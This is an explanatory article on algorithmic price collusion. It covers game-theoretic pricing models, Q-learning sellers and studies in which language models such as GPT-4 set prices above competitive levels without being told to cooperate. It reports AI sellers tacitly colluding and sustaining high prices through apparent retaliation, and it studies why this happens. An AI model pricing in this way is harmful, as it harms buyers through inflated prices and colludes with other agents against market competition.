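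For example, suppose prices are multiples of 0.01, with a maximum of 2.00. If both sellers charge 2.00, each earns 0.333, and a seller who cuts to 1.99 earns 0.339. Both sellers delete 2.00, then 1.99, and so on down to 1.49. They also delete the low prices, from the bottom up to 1.46, because raising the lowest remaining price always increases profit. Only 1.47 and 1.48 survive. The sellers are in equilibrium on this grid if both charge 1.47 or both charge 1.48.

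Nisan and Zerah prove that on any grid that spans the Nash price, iterated elimination leaves only prices within two grid steps of it. Each deleted price is dominated by a single other price, so their general theorem implies that two domination-avoiding agents charge prices within this range in a share of rounds that tends to one. They also simulated multiplicative weights and another standard no-regret rule for a million rounds on a grid of 15 prices, and both converged to the competitive price.

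### High prices without regret

Nisan and Zerah show that low external regret alone doesn't rule out high prices. In their example, buyers can't leave the market, production is free and price sensitivity is 1. The Nash price is 2, and there is no monopoly price because the sellers' joint profit rises without limit as they raise prices together.

Suppose both sellers charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other round. They split the buyers equally, so each earns an average of 2.73 a round. The best fixed price a seller could switch to is about 26.75, which would earn 25.75 in the expensive round but almost nothing in the others, for an average of 2.34. A fixed price low enough to compete in the cheap rounds would earn even less, because the seller would forgo the high price in the expensive round. Since no fixed price would earn more than 2.73 a round, neither seller has any external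 regret, although both always charge more than the Nash price.

Nisan and Zerah prove that such a pattern exists with both prices above any level we choose, so some no-regret agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices. The sellers need matching scripts, as did the agents that alternated between dominated strategies. A seller could gain by undercutting separately at each of the two prices, so agents with no swap regret would abandon the pattern.

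### Q-learning sellers

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a learning rule for an agent whose actions affect the situations it will face later. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns π and reaches state $s'$, it updates that one entry:

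$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-α)\,Q(s,a) + α\left[π + δ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers play the pricing game with 15 possible prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97. Elimination leaves only two of those prices, 1.47 and 1.51. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each seller's table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The sellers began by choosing at random and explored less over time. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took between 400,000 and several million rounds.

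Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit the sellers captured. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and 85% in their main case. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same market. They told each model to maximize long-run profit but didn't reveal the demand formula or suggest cooperating. Each model received up to 100 rounds of history and wrote notes for its next turn. In runs of only 300 rounds, the models reached prices above the Nash level.

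The wording of the prompt affected prices. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and sellers using it came close to monopoly profits. Another included a statement that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume, and it led to lower prices, averaging 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured 43% of the profit gap.

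The results also differ between models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used a version with four sellers, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee tested each provider's cheapest model with minimal reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the profit gap, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none of it because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

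### How valuing the future changes the game

When two sellers both charge 1.93, either could raise its profit in the current round from 0.337 to 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66. A domination-avoiding agent compares prices by their current-round profit, so it eventually cuts. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also counts future profit. If both sellers kept charging 1.93 forever, its discounted total would be 6.75. It will forgo the extra 0.074 if it expects the cut to lower its discounted total from the next round onwards by more than 0.078. A permanent return to the Nash price would lower that total by 2.29.

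Q-learning can settle on prices that iterated elimination rules out because its estimate of an action's value includes the value of the state the action leads to. Memory alone doesn't explain this, since agents that keep a separate domination-avoiding learner for each previous pair of prices still end up near the Nash price.

Such an agent is really choosing among strategies for the repeated game, where a strategy can make today's price depend on yesterday's. One possibility is to charge 1.93 until somebody undercuts and then charge 1.47 forever. If both sellers use this grim trigger, neither gains by undercutting as long as

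$$\frac{0.337}{1-δ} \;\ge\; 0.412 + \frac{0.223\,δ}{1-δ}, \qquad \text{which means } δ \ge 0.39.$$

The grim trigger is then an equilibrium strategy that survives elimination, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though elimination rules out the price of 1.93 in the single-round game.

The folk theorem generalizes this. Roughly, if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the pricing game, the grim trigger alone can support any shared price between 1.47 and about 2.35, because each seller earns more than 0.223 at every price in that range. Patient sellers therefore needn't follow the single-round game's sharp prediction, but the repeated game has so many equilibria that it rules out very little. The folk theorem also doesn't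 explain how sellers who learn by trial and error would find one of these equilibria.

### The case for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues argue that their sellers did learn strategies of this kind. After play had settled, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. This punishment made the first seller's cut unprofitable. In about half of the sessions in their main case, they judged each seller's strategy to be a best response to the other's along the path of play.

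The sellers' patience also mattered. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the level the grim trigger requires, the share of the profit gap that the sellers captured fell to 16%. That is almost competitive, since they would capture 12% if both charged 1.51, the higher of the two prices that survive elimination. But the share rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which punishment can't explain. The researchers suspect that the lower discount factor also changed how fast the sellers learned.

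### The case for a failure to learn

High prices can also persist because the sellers never discover that a different strategy would earn them more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this kind of collusion "spurious", in contrast to "genuine" collusion sustained by rewards and punishments. It also cites work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that attributes the high prices of Q-learning sellers to imperfect exploration.

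Pricing algorithms can settle on high prices even when they can't punish rivals. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai obtained high prices from bandit algorithms with no memory of their rivals' prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that short-sighted Q-learning sellers reached competitive prices if they updated their estimates for every price after each round, instead of only for the price they had charged. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply that these studies used a different way of exploring, and that sellers who explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

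Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that claim directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market, then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. They confirmed the original finding that a forced one-round cut usually led the rival to cut its price too, and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Further tests gave a different picture:

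| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Start from every possible pair of prices | In 914 pairs, play always returned to the same price or cycle |
| Match sellers with a grim-trigger rival that starts by cooperating | 77% undercut it within four rounds |
| Match sellers from different pairs | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price |
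| Calculate each seller's best reply to its partner | The best reply earned 17.5% more on average |

Some of these results are weaker evidence against punishment than others. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. Sellers with different trigger prices might also punish each other when first matched, but prices fell just as far between sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price.

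The last test is the most damaging, because a threat sustains high prices in equilibrium only if no deviation pays, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained by deviating. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found equilibrium in half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the results differ because the earlier study checked only single price changes, after which the seller went back to its usual strategy. A seller who planned several moves ahead could do better. Training also differed, since all 1,024 pairs stopped after two million rounds whether or not they had settled. But in five other pairs, trained until their strategies were stable, the best reply still earned 10.4% more.

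Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a grim trigger into one of the sellers' tables by hand, so the tables were large enough to hold a real punishment strategy. They argue that the sellers didn't learn one because exploration fades as prices settle, so the sellers stop visiting most states and their estimates for those states stay poor. If so, a Q-learning seller can still avoid a price cut because of its estimate of what would follow, but that estimate may be wrong.

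The rival's reaction makes the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, but the high prices persist partly because the sellers never try better deviations. This is closer to a failure to learn than to an equilibrium of the repeated game. The evidence covers only one simple form of Q-learning in one market, so sellers that learn more thoroughly might still find strategies that punish effectively.

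### Do language models punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the notes and prices of language-model sellers. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affected prices, and concern about price wars helped keep prices high.

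The evidence that sellers retaliated is weaker. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the other seller lowered its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. A seller choosing the best reply to the rival's last price would have cut by about 0.04, so this response needn't be a punishment. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold the highest price among the models that settled. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

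Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, argue that a failure to optimize can't explain the behavior of language models. In their markets, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. The models reached competitive prices when their rivals always played the Nash equilibrium or best responded, but kept prices high when they played each other. This suggests that the models can find a good reply when a rival's behavior leads them towards it, but it doesn't establish that they would lose by deviating from the high prices they reach together. Establishing that would require calculating best replies, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for Q-learning. This is much harder for a language model, because its next choice can depend on a hundred rounds of history and its own notes.
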